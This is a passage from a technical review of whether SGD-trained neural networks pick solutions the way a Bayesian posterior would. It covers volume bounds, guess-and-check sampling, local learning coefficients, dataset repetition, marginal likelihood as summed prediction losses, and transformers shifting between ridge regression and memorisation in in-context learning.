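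Madhow and Wang use the construction to study a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit. Suppose a network of width w can represent the target, and the learner uses a larger network of width W and depth D. The target constrains about wWD weights, so the weights that compute it take up at least a share q^(−wWD) of the total volume, where 1/q is the fraction of its range left to each constrained weight. A weight setting that is wrong on a fraction t of new inputs fits n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn). Good fits therefore dominate once tn exceeds wWD log q, and the learner's error is at most about

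wWD log q / n.

Counting all the weights of the large network would give W²D instead of wWD, a hundred times more if w is 10 and W is 1,000. But the bound still grows with width and depth, so the guarantee is weaker for larger networks. Wrong labels weaken it further. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is at best about W times that fraction, so with 100 units per layer it guarantees nothing once 1% of the labels are wrong.

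The volume at tolerance ε is roughly cε^λ, where λ is the LLC, so it also depends on the constant c. One region may have λ = 5 and c = 1, and another λ = 6 and c = 1,000,000. At a tolerance of 0.001, the second region is a thousand times larger despite its higher LLC, and the first becomes larger only at tolerances below one millionth. A method that favours large volumes therefore doesn't necessarily favour low LLCs.

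### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues asked whether SGD finds each function about as often as Bayesian inference predicts. Skalse, the critic of singular learning theory, was a co-author. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They identified a function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions. They trained the network a million times from random starting weights, stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

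For the Bayesian prediction, they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches a randomly initialised network in the limit of infinite width. They could sample from its posterior directly with squared-error loss, but cross-entropy loss, which is more common in classification, required a further approximation called expectation propagation.

The most common functions had similar probabilities under both methods, typically within a factor of ten, and the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for convolutional and recurrent networks, for film reviews, ionosphere measurements and images of clothing, and for several variants of SGD, including Adam.

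The agreement is less surprising than the number of possible functions suggests. Errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a function is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will therefore give similar probabilities to many functions. The experiment measured complexity by the share of test images close to a decision boundary, not by the effective dimension of the weights. This share tended to be lower for more probable functions.

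The agreement became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, but was much weaker when 20% of the training labels were random. SGD then had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and the functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the posterior does not depend on batch size.

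Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by the size of basins of attraction. If one function occupies many orders of magnitude more volume than another, far more starting points probably lead to it. Random labels reduce the differences in volume, so other influences can matter more. Unlike the theory of SGD as a tempered posterior, this explanation does not require training to reach a steady state.

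### Guess and check

A more direct test, called "guess and check", avoids the infinite-width approximation by drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data. This produces exact samples from a posterior that is the prior restricted to weights that fit. Chiang and colleagues reported that these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to unsuitable starting weights. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. Such large weights make the outputs very confident, so the loss is tiny once the network classifies every training image correctly,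 and SGD practically stops. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check stayed the same, because multiplying a layer of this network by a positive constant does not change its classifications.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, and accuracy on new images improved in almost every case. Even when a network already classifies every training image correctly, SGD can improve it, because moving the decision boundary further from those images lowers the cross-entropy loss. The two methods therefore produced fits with different losses, so the accuracy gap between them does not come purely from how they choose among equally good fits. Still, SGD was more accurate after a single pass through the data, when its losses, adjusted for the scale of the weights, were comparable to those of guess and check.

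Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of three kinds of network. Greater width improved SGD but hardly affected guess and check, or the probability that random weights fit the data. Greater depth made guess and check worse, and made SGD either worse or no better. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their datasets had only two classes and at most 32 images. Random networks become less likely to fit the data as the dataset grows, much as someone labelling 32 images by coin flips would need about four billion attempts to get them all right.

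### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that width and depth can have opposite effects on guess and check. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The model represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, as in a deep linear network, optionally with an activation function between them.

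If the unknown 2×2 matrix has rank one, three nonzero entries determine the fourth, so a learner that prefers low rank will get it right. But a learner that treats the entries as independent can infer nothing about the fourth from the other three. With random weights, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become independent and normally distributed as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues prove that, in this limit, guess and check does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. At width k, with a Gaussian prior, the two methods' probabilities of success differ by an amount of order 1/√k. The theorem covers networks with antisymmetric activations, such as tanh, or with no activations.

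Depth helps because each additional random matrix stretches some directions more than others. These differences multiply until one direction dominates, so the product is close to rank one. If the correct matrix also has rank one and the measurements are informative enough, a deep product that fits them is close to the correct matrix, with a probability of failure of order 1/d at depth d. This theorem covers only linear networks, with a prior that keeps the size of the product fixed.

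An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in two-layer linear networks of any width. In experiments with 5×5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations.

Calculating the LLC (λ) suggests why the posterior loses its preference for low rank in wide networks. If the data determine the whole 5×5 matrix and there are five hidden units, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 10.5 for a rank-one matrix and λ = 12.5 for a full-rank one. With ten or more hidden units, λ is 12.5 for both. Gradient descent from small weights still learns one mode at a time in the wide network, so its preference for low rank there comes from its training dynamics rather than from a difference in λ.

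The theorem about width assumes a fixed tolerance for the training loss. Alexander and colleagues leave open whether a strict enough tolerance could make guess and check succeed at any width. The equal values of λ suggest that it could not, at least in the two-layer linear case.

### How the gap changes with more data

Other experiments had favoured random sampling. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated volumes for a small network that classified points arranged in spirals. A typical network that fit the training data perfectly had very high test accuracy, and accuracy rose with depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used methods from molecular simulation on four tasks. Typical networks with low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained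 by SGD, especially when the networks were narrow.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the results conflicted because the datasets differed in size. They studied image networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each of which could only be +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a count of weight settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. They estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight space:

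1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Propose flipping a few weights, and compute the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the move with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above one.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f greater than one, which makes a return to that pair less likely.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue, until f is almost one.

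Common pairs end up with high estimates, which make the walk visit them less often. Once it visits all pairs equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues then found the most common test accuracy among settings that classify all training images correctly. The counts fall so steeply on either side of this value that guess and check would almost certainly find a setting with a test accuracy close to it.

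The table compares this accuracy with that of full-batch gradient training for their smallest network.

| Training images | Digits: random fits | Digits: gradient training | Clothing: random fits | Clothing: gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient training fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on the digits, and from 27 to 9 on the clothing. It was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three architectures, with both full and small batches, though it grew between 300 and 600 images in four of the twelve comparisons.

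Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, because both accuracies are approaching 100%. On the digits, with 30 images, random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient training, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many, so the relative advantage of gradient training grew. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Small batches do not seem to cause the advantage, since full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons.

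Pakman and colleagues propose that dataset size reconciles the findings. With few images, as in Peleg and Hein's study, perfect fits vary widely in quality, and gradient training finds unusually good ones. With more images, perfect fits become more alike, so a typical one does nearly as well as a trained network. The counts support this explanation, as they became more concentrated around the most common accuracy as the dataset grew.

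Pakman and colleagues say that Yang and colleagues used many examples in their experiments, which fits this account. Network size may also matter, since in one of those experiments random fits lost their advantage once the network was wide enough. However, in the binary networks, random fits did slightly better in the wider architecture in five of six comparisons, so the theorem about wide factorisations does not seem to extend to these ReLU networks.

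Sampling and gradient training can find different solutions even when both generalise. On modular arithmetic, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled from high-volume regions with networks trained by AdamW (Adam with weight decay). After the networks had memorised some new, noisy data, the sampled ones still scored about 95% on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%. The sampled networks also had weight matrices of higher effective rank. If effective rank measures dimension, the networks from high-volume regions had the more complex solutions here.

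Gradient training can also miss good solutions that take up most of the volume. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this failure to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, because the weights settle into solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data.

### Volume around a single trained network

Guess-and-check and the Wang–Landau algorithm work only for small networks or small datasets. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Scherlis and Belrose, instead estimates the volume of the region around one trained network where its outputs stay almost the same. The method picks a random direction in weight space and finds how far the weights can move before the outputs differ from the original ones by more than a set limit, usually an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. Averaging over many directions gives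 the volume, measured as a probability under the distribution of starting weights.

The volume is hard to estimate because, with N weights, a distance r contributes roughly r^N to it. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the weights can move 1% further counts about 10^14,700 times as much. A few very long directions therefore account for most of the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose use statistics from the Adam optimiser to sample flat directions more often, then correct for the uneven sampling. This raises the estimates, but in practice they are still lower bounds.

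For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network at random is one in 10^360,000,000, or almost 12 zeros for every weight. The volume of weight space occupied by equivalent networks fell quickly early in training and then more slowly. If a smaller volume means a more complex solution, this agrees with the ordering claim.

They also trained two image networks on CIFAR-10, one of which was "poisoned" with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both reached low training loss, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and ended up with the smaller volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, until about 30,000 steps, when its errors on the separate set and on the validation set began to diverge.

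The volume shrank roughly as the tolerance to the power N/2, the rate expected if every weight mattered. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this is because they compare outputs instead of losses, or because the Gaussian prior limits the flat directions. The sampling method alone could also produce this exponent. A random direction nearly always has some component along a curved one, so the distance r shrinks as the square root of the tolerance even if most directions are flat. These estimates can therefore reveal differences in volume without revealing differences in λ.

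They also do not show that SGD selects solutions by volume. Scherlis and Belrose express the odds of ending in one low-loss region rather than another as the ratio of the regions' volumes times the ratio of the average densities at which training places weights in them. They estimated volumes but not densities. The poisoned network also had a different training loss, so a small volume is not needed to explain why ordinary training does not find it.

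### What agreement with random sampling would mean

If SGD and guess and check did find the same functions equally often, the architecture could account for the whole preference, with the optimiser adding little. An optimiser that moved from random starting weights to the nearest perfect fit would tend to end up in regions that take up more of the weight space, even though it never compares solutions and has no noise that could act as a temperature. If the architecture were responsible, other optimisers should find similar solutions, but in the experiments SGD and Muon learned shared layers of very different rank.

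Agreement among perfect fits would support the tie-breaking claim only if the favoured solutions also had lower effective dimension. It could not support the trade-off claim, because guess and check rejects every imperfect fit.

Allowing some error does not fix this by itself. In the earlier example, solution A has λ = 10, and solution B has λ = 15 and a loss 0.01 lower. If random search accepts any weights with a loss up to 0.005 above B's best, it can find only B. If it accepts a loss up to 0.02 above B's best, A's volume is about 300,000 times B's, assuming equal constants. If the average losses are the same, these results are identical for 1,000 examples and for 100,000, whereas the posterior switches from A to B at about 4,170. Random search would make a similar switch only if the experimenter tightened the tolerance roughly in proportion to 1/n.

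## Training time and amount of data: when they are interchangeable

Whether the posterior gives more weight to a simple or a complex solution depends on the number of examples, n, while a training curve shows how a network changes over training steps. To compare the two, we need to know how n relates to the number of steps.

In one-pass training, every batch contains new examples, so after t steps with a batch size of b the network has seen n = bt examples. It is natural to compare the network with the posterior for those n examples, which shifts towards more complex solutions as n grows. In the earlier example, the posterior switches from solution A to solution B at about 4,170 examples, and a run with batches of 10 would reach that number at about step 417.

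If training instead repeats a fixed dataset, as in the toy model of superposition, n stops growing after the first pass, so a shift in the posterior cannot explain later changes.

### How far repetition can replace new data

Early in training, repeated examples often work almost as well as new ones. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, trained image networks on 50,000 images for 100 passes, and the same architectures on 5 million images for one pass. The images were synthetic imitations of CIFAR-10, which is too small for this comparison. After equal numbers of steps, the two versions had similar errors on new images until the one with 50,000 images had almost fitted its training set. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the final errors of the two versions were often within three percentage points of each other.

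A posterior given 5 million examples is far more concentrated than one given 50,000, and can favour more complex solutions. If training traded fit against dimension according to the number of distinct examples, we might expect the networks' test errors to diverge well before the end of training. Their similarity suggests that the number of steps determines most of the training path, as it does under gradient flow. However, networks with similar test errors can still differ in effective dimension.

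Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, calculated when repetition stops helping in linear regression. With the best constant learning rate, K passes of SGD over N examples are worth about KN new examples, provided that K is much smaller than log N. When K is much larger than log N, the average excess loss is about

σ²d / 2N,

where d is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The number of passes no longer matters. If σ² is one, this is λ/N with λ = d/2, which is also the posterior's average excess loss after N examples. In this model, then, repetition can bring SGD up to the accuracy of Bayesian inference on the same data, but no further.

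If the loss curves equally in all directions, their formula implies that endless passes over a million examples are worth about as much as one pass over 3.5 million new examples. They also found that, in language models, the useful number of passes grew with the size of the dataset, in proportion to log N.

Too much repetition can even do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of language models with between 15 million and a billion weights, for up to 16 passes through the data. Repeated text led to a higher loss than they would expect from the same amount of new text, and this excess loss grew more than proportionally with the number of repeats. It was greater for larger models and smaller datasets. Raising weight decay to ten times its standard value cut the coefficient of the excess loss by about 70%.

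### The marginal likelihood as a sum of prediction losses

The probability of a whole dataset is the probability of the first example, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms gives

log P(D) = log P(D₁) + log P(D₂ | D₁) + … + log P(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁).

Each term is the log-probability that the model gives to the next example after updating on the earlier ones. A model that predicts well after only a few examples therefore tends to have a high marginal likelihood.

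Suppose a coin's probability of heads, or bias, is unknown, and all values from zero to one are equally plausible at first. After h heads in k tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(k + 2). The table shows this model over four tosses. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. The last column, used in the next subsection, is the average loss if we predict with one bias drawn at random from the current posterior.

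| Toss | Probability given to the result | Loss | Average loss with one sampled bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 1.39 | 1.83 |
| Heads | 3/5 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Total | 1/20 (product) | 3.00 | 3.92 |

Averaging the probability of this sequence over all biases also gives 1/20. A model that assumes a fair coin has no parameters to fit and gives the sequence a probability of 1/16, so the evidence slightly favours the fair coin. If three quarters of the tosses are still heads as more are made, the two models are about even after eight tosses, and the odds favour the model with an unknown bias by 32 to one after 40.

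The best fixed bias, ¾, has a total loss of 2.25 on the four tosses, so learning the bias adds 0.75 to the loss. After 400 tosses with the same share of heads, it adds 2.9, close to ½ log 400, which is the dimension penalty in the free energy formula with λ = ½. In general, the average excess loss per example is about λ/n after n examples, as *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) also derives, and these losses add up to about λ log n. A lower λ therefore means faster learning if we measure speed in examples, not steps.

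The same sum can be used to estimate description length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) estimates the length of a trained model as the area between the loss curve and the final loss in a one-pass training run. The paper acknowledges that this method is not rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another.

Both uses require measuring the loss on each example before training on it. If labels are assigned at random from ten equally common classes, no learner can average a loss below log 10, about 2.3, on examples it has not seen, but a network can memorise the labels over repeated passes. A low total training loss over many passes may therefore reflect fast memorisation.

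Learning fast must also mean a low total loss, not just good accuracy early on. Lotfi and colleagues compared two sums of sine and cosine waves, one with three frequencies and one with nine, on data from a function with nine. The larger model predicted new points better after about 50 examples, but its marginal likelihood was lower than the smaller model's until there were 297, because its poor early predictions still counted against it. A prior that shrank the high frequencies removed this disadvantage.

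This example suggests a way to tell an optimiser from a posterior. SGD keeps no running total of past prediction losses. If it moved to whichever solution currently predicted new data better, it would switch almost 250 examples before the posterior did.

Lotfi and colleagues concluded that models that train faster need not have a higher marginal likelihood. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) retains the link between the two by defining training speed as the area under the learning curve. The wider debate over whether to choose models by marginal likelihood at all is far from settled, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023).

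### Training speed in linear models and deep networks

Gradient descent can estimate a closely related sum in linear models, as Lyle, Schut and colleagues showed in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020). They use a method called sample-then-optimise:

1. Draw starting weights from the prior, and add random noise to the labels used for training.
2. Predict the next example and record the loss.
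3. Add that example to the training data. Run gradient descent to convergence on the total squared error, plus a penalty on distance from the starting weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no examples remain, then add up the losses.

In the one-weight model from the first section, step 3 ends at

w = (w₀ + Σ x(y + ε)) / (n + 1),

where w₀ is the starting weight and ε is the noise added to each label. If we repeat the procedure with new random draws, w has an average of Σxy/(n + 1) and a variance of 1/(n + 1), exactly like the posterior. All the randomness comes from the starting weight and the label noise, and none from batches. The amount of data matters because the squared error grows with n, while the penalty keeps a fixed strength. Lyle and colleagues extend the result to infinitely wide networks trained with a suitable procedure.

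The losses add up, on average, to a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The bound is not tight because each prediction uses one sample from the posterior instead of averaging over all of it. For the coin, this makes the total loss 3.92 instead of 3.00.

The bound and the marginal likelihood can rank models differently. In a regular model with d weights, a short calculation gives a dimension penalty of d log n in the bound, twice the usual (d/2) log n. If solutions A and B were regular models with 20 and 30 weights, the switch between them would occur at about 9,100 examples under the bound, instead of 4,170. Averaging the predictions of several samples brings the bound closer to the marginal likelihood. The two agreed on the best model in the three linear problems that Lyle and colleagues tried.

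Sample-then-optimise differs from ordinary training because gradient descent has to converge again after every new example. "Training speed" here is measured in examples and does not describe the order in which a network learns features within one run. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) objected similarly that the theory assumes Bayesian updating, while most training uses stochastic optimisation.

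Lyle and colleagues also consider a linear layer that learns to combine the predictions of several models, where each model predicts an example before being trained on it. They prove that if all the models' predictions correlate equally with the targets and their errors are uncorrelated, the best least-squares combination gives the largest weight to the model with the highest bound. Under these conditions, each model's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its errors.

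This matches the Bayesian ranking but not the strength of the preference. Suppose two models have error variances of 1 and 2, and the label noise has variance 1. The better model gets twice the weight, whether there are 100 examples or 100,000. The Bayesian odds implied by the bound are e⁵⁰ to 1 after 100 examples and grow exponentially with the number of examples. So the theorem does not establish that the rate at which SGD trades dimension against fit depends on the amount of data, which the trade-off claim requires.

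For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks of various sizes on images of clothing, and combined their outputs in a linear layer. Networks with a lower total training loss did better on new images, and the better networks received larger weights. Training the networks and the linear layer together on the combined prediction widened the differences in weight. This may be because each network's gradient is multiplied by its weight in the combination, so a network that learns early goes on to learn even faster. The modes of a deep linear network grow in much the same way.

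They found a similar pattern inside a single network. They grouped the units of the last hidden layer by the size of their outgoing weights and tested how well each group could predict the class on its own. Groups with larger weights had a lower total loss over training, both on clothing images and on CIFAR-10.

These experiments link training speed to test performance and to the weights that SGD assigns, but they do not measure the marginal likelihood of the deep networks. The reviewers liked the paper overall, though one described the connection to marginal likelihood in deep networks as more uncertain, and the NeurIPS meta-reviewer found the step to deep networks "not quite convincing". Another reviewer asked for larger datasets and comparisons with standard methods.

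### Changing the size of the dataset

Varying the number of data points, n, tests the trade-off claim more directly than observing a single training run, because it changes where the posterior concentrates but leaves the path of gradient flow unchanged if the averages in the data stay the same.

One-pass training allows a similar test if the experimenter changes the batch size and keeps the learning rate constant. A switch that depended on having seen 4,170 examples would come at step 417 with batches of 10, but at step 42 with batches of 100. Under gradient flow, the switch would come at the same step in both runs. The comparison is imperfect because smaller batches also make the gradients noisier.

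Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, varied the number of training examples and asked whether networks change solution where an optimal two-part code would. Such a code first describes a model and then the labels, given the model's predictions. With n examples, its expected length is

C + n × (average loss),

where C is the description length of the model and the loss is in bits. The code switches to a more complex model once n exceeds the increase in C divided by the decrease in loss.

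Under the code, the penalty for complexity is fixed, whereas in the free energy formula it grows with log n. The two predictions are hard to tell apart over a modest range of n. If both predict a switch at 4,170 examples, halving the difference in loss moves it to 8,340 under the code and to about 9,100 under the free energy formula.

The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least five. The images came from EMNIST, a collection with 280,000 digits, and Marty and colleagues added other clues to the label:

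- In Scenario A, the shape of the digit always gave the correct label, while its colour did so in 75% of images. Using colour alone costs at least 0.81 bits per label. If the shape model's description were 811 bits longer, the code would switch from colour to shape at about 1,000 examples.
- In Scenario B, they flipped 15% of the labels, so the shape was right only 85% of the time. Two opposite colour schemes were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. A column of 32 pixels at the edge of each image, the watermark, contained one of 50 patterns for each scheme. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the scheme, and then the label from the colour.

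To estimate description lengths, they trained networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label, and measured the area between the learning curve and the final loss. They also included partly trained versions of these networks, which had shorter descriptions but higher losses. They then trained new networks on the full task at each dataset size, ten times per size up to 500 examples and three times per size above that. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. To see which feature a network used, they shuffled that feature among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy.

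The networks in Scenario A relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. In Scenario B, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and shifted to the watermark at larger ones, so more data made them more dependent on a clue that would fail if the watermarks changed.

Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with different noise levels and numbers of watermark patterns. The predicted and observed switching points were close in value and had a correlation of 0.976. As the code predicts, noisier colours led to an earlier switch to shape, and more patterns delayed the switch to the watermark.

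However, the networks switched less abruptly than the code, using both features near the predicted point. Marty and colleagues explain that each of their candidate models relied on a separate feature, whereas a real network can combine what it has learned about several.

This is better evidence for a data-dependent preference than a single training run can provide, but it does not establish the trade-off claim. A network with 256 units per layer can probably memorise a few hundred images, so it could rely on colour and still fit every training label by memorising the exceptions. Training would then have selected among solutions that all fit the data perfectly, without giving up any fit.

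The agreement with the code is also only partly independent evidence, because the description lengths behind the prediction came from how many examples similar networks needed to learn each feature. Noisier colours also reduce the accuracy lost by shuffling colour, so the measured switch to shape would come earlier even if the networks used shape exactly as before.

Training time also varied with the amount of data. With batches of 64, one pass takes 8 steps for 500 examples and 782 steps for 50,000. Marty and colleagues stopped each run when it improved too little over three passes, so networks with more data could take many more steps before stopping. Training for the same number of steps at every dataset size and recording the training loss and the LLC would help separate a trade-off from these other explanations.

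## Transformers that change solution during training

A shift in the posterior could explain why a network changes solution partway through one-pass training. Carroll and colleagues studied such a change in transformers, networks that process a sequence and let each position use information from earlier ones. They tested whether the loss and LLC of two competing solutions could explain when the change happens.

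### Two ways to solve a regression task

Each input sequence contains up to 16 examples of one regression task, defined by a list of eight numbers, t. Each example pairs a random vector x with a number y, which equals t·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. The network receives the earlier pairs and a new x, and predicts the new y. Its weights stay fixed while it processes the sequence, so it has to infer t from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning.

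Before training, Carroll and colleagues drew M tasks from a bell curve, and every training sequence used one of these M tasks. The network can then predict well in two ways:

- Ridge regression, the general solution, allows for every possible t but treats values near zero as more plausible. Its estimate is (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY, where X and Y contain the examples seen so far. It works equally well on new tasks.
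- The memorising solution allows only for the M training tasks. It averages them, giving each task the weight exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples seen so far.

Suppose that each task is a single number t, the training tasks are 1 and −1, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates t as 0.5/1.125 = 0.44. The memorising solution gives the two training tasks weights of e⁻¹ and e⁻⁹, so it estimates t as 0.999. This is much better than the ridge estimate if the sequence comes from a training task, but much worse if it comes from a new task with t = 0.5.

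For any finite M, the memorising solution has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, because the distribution of training tasks gets closer to the bell curve they were drawn from.

### Passing through ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues trained one network for each of 23 values of M, from 1 to 32,768, and another that could receive any task from the bell curve. All the networks had two layers and 2.65 million weights, with the same initial values. Each trained for 150,000 steps without weight decay, using Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size to each weight. Every step used 1,024 new sequences.

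With up to 128 training tasks, the networks ended close to the memorising solution. With 362 or more, they ended close to ridge regression. The two networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended between these solutions, and their losses were still falling slowly.

For the networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialised in the training tasks. The table shows when this loss was lowest.

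| Training tasks M | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |

They also recorded each network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and plotted the main directions in which these predictions varied. With few tasks, the path of the predictions led directly to the memorising solution. With more tasks, it bent further towards ridge regression on the way. Such plots can show bends even for random walks, so the loss on new tasks is stronger evidence. Three smaller transformers behaved similarly.

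### What loss and LLC predict

Carroll and colleagues explain these results with the posterior's trade-off between loss and LLC. They make three predictions:

1. With few tasks, the memorising solution has both lower loss and lower LLC than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it.
2. With an intermediate number, it has lower loss but higher LLC, so training should approach ridge regression first and leave it later.
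3. With many tasks, it has only slightly lower loss and much higher LLC, so training should still be at ridge regression when the run ends.

The measurements partly match. The difference in loss between the two ideal solutions shrinks as the number of tasks, M, grows. The estimated LLC of the networks that memorised rises with M and exceeds that of the ridge networks at around the value of M where the transient phase begins. The crossing could easily have occurred at a different M, so its location is evidence for a link between the LLC and the path of training.

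However, the estimated LLC of the memorising networks levels off above M = 32, although the passing phase gets longer up to at least M = 128. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have memorised their tasks incompletely. Above the threshold, no network reached the memorising solution, so the researchers could not measure its LLC there.

### The posterior would have switched much earlier

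If n is the number of sequences seen so far, a rough calculation shows that the timing does not fit the posterior. After five, six or seven examples, the memorising solution almost always identifies the task, while ridge regression still has no information about three, two or one of the eight directions respectively. Each missing direction adds 1 to the squared error. Averaged over the 16 predictions in a sequence, this alone makes ridge regression's loss more than 0.3 higher than the memorising solution's, even with 362 tasks.

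With 128 tasks, the network was closest to ridge regression after 14,700 steps, or about 15 million sequences. For the posterior to still favour ridge regression at that point, the memorising solution's LLC would have to be about 270,000 higher than ridge regression's. With nβ = 30, the setting used for these LLC estimates, sampling around the memorising solution would have to raise the loss by over 9,000 more than sampling around ridge regression. By comparison, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 8. The LLC estimates may be too low, but they are unlikely to be too low by that much.

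The case is clearer for the networks above the threshold. Over the full 153.6 million sequences, ridge regression's worse fit adds more than 46 million to its free energy. An LLC cannot exceed half the number of weights, and half is 1.3 million here, so the dimension term can offset at most 25 million of that. If the network has weights that memorise the tasks accurately, the posterior would favour them by the end of training, whatever their LLC.

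Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account predicts an eventual departure from ridge regression at every M, and consider several reasons why it did not happen. The network may be too small to memorise so many tasks, and smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. Training may have been too short, since the calculation above rules out a shortage of data in the Bayesian sense but not a shortage of optimisation steps. However, near the threshold the loss on new tasks was lowest at around step 30,000, long before training ended. The network may also lose its ability to change as training goes on, or training may not follow the Bayesian rule.

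Treating gradient noise as temperature does not explain the change either. The learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, and the networks with 16 to 128 tasks all moved away from ridge regression during this time. If a higher learning rate means a higher temperature, the increase should have pushed them towards ridge regression, the simpler solution.

### Explanations based on learning speed

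A network might also use ridge regression temporarily because it is quicker to learn. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a similar temporary phase in two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network can either estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence or recognise which training chain produced it.

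Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds for K. The first depends on which circuit forms faster, where a circuit is the part of the network that carries out one of the strategies. Below this threshold, the memorising circuit forms first and the network never generalises well. Above it, the general circuit takes about the same number of steps to form for any K. Between the thresholds, the network generalises first and memorises later. The general phase has a length roughly proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ makes the phase about four times as long. They suggest that above K₂ the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it continues to generalise indefinitely. A similar limit in the regression transformers would explain why they never stop using ridge regression above their threshold.

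The passing phase also occurs in models where the two solutions cannot differ in LLC. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) analyses the same regression problem for kernel methods, which combine fixed functions of the input and learn only the coefficients. The loss of such a model is exactly quadratic, so every best fit has the same LLC and ridge regression is not a separate minimum. Yet as the amount of data grows, the model first learns the average training task, then approximates ridge regression, and finally memorises.

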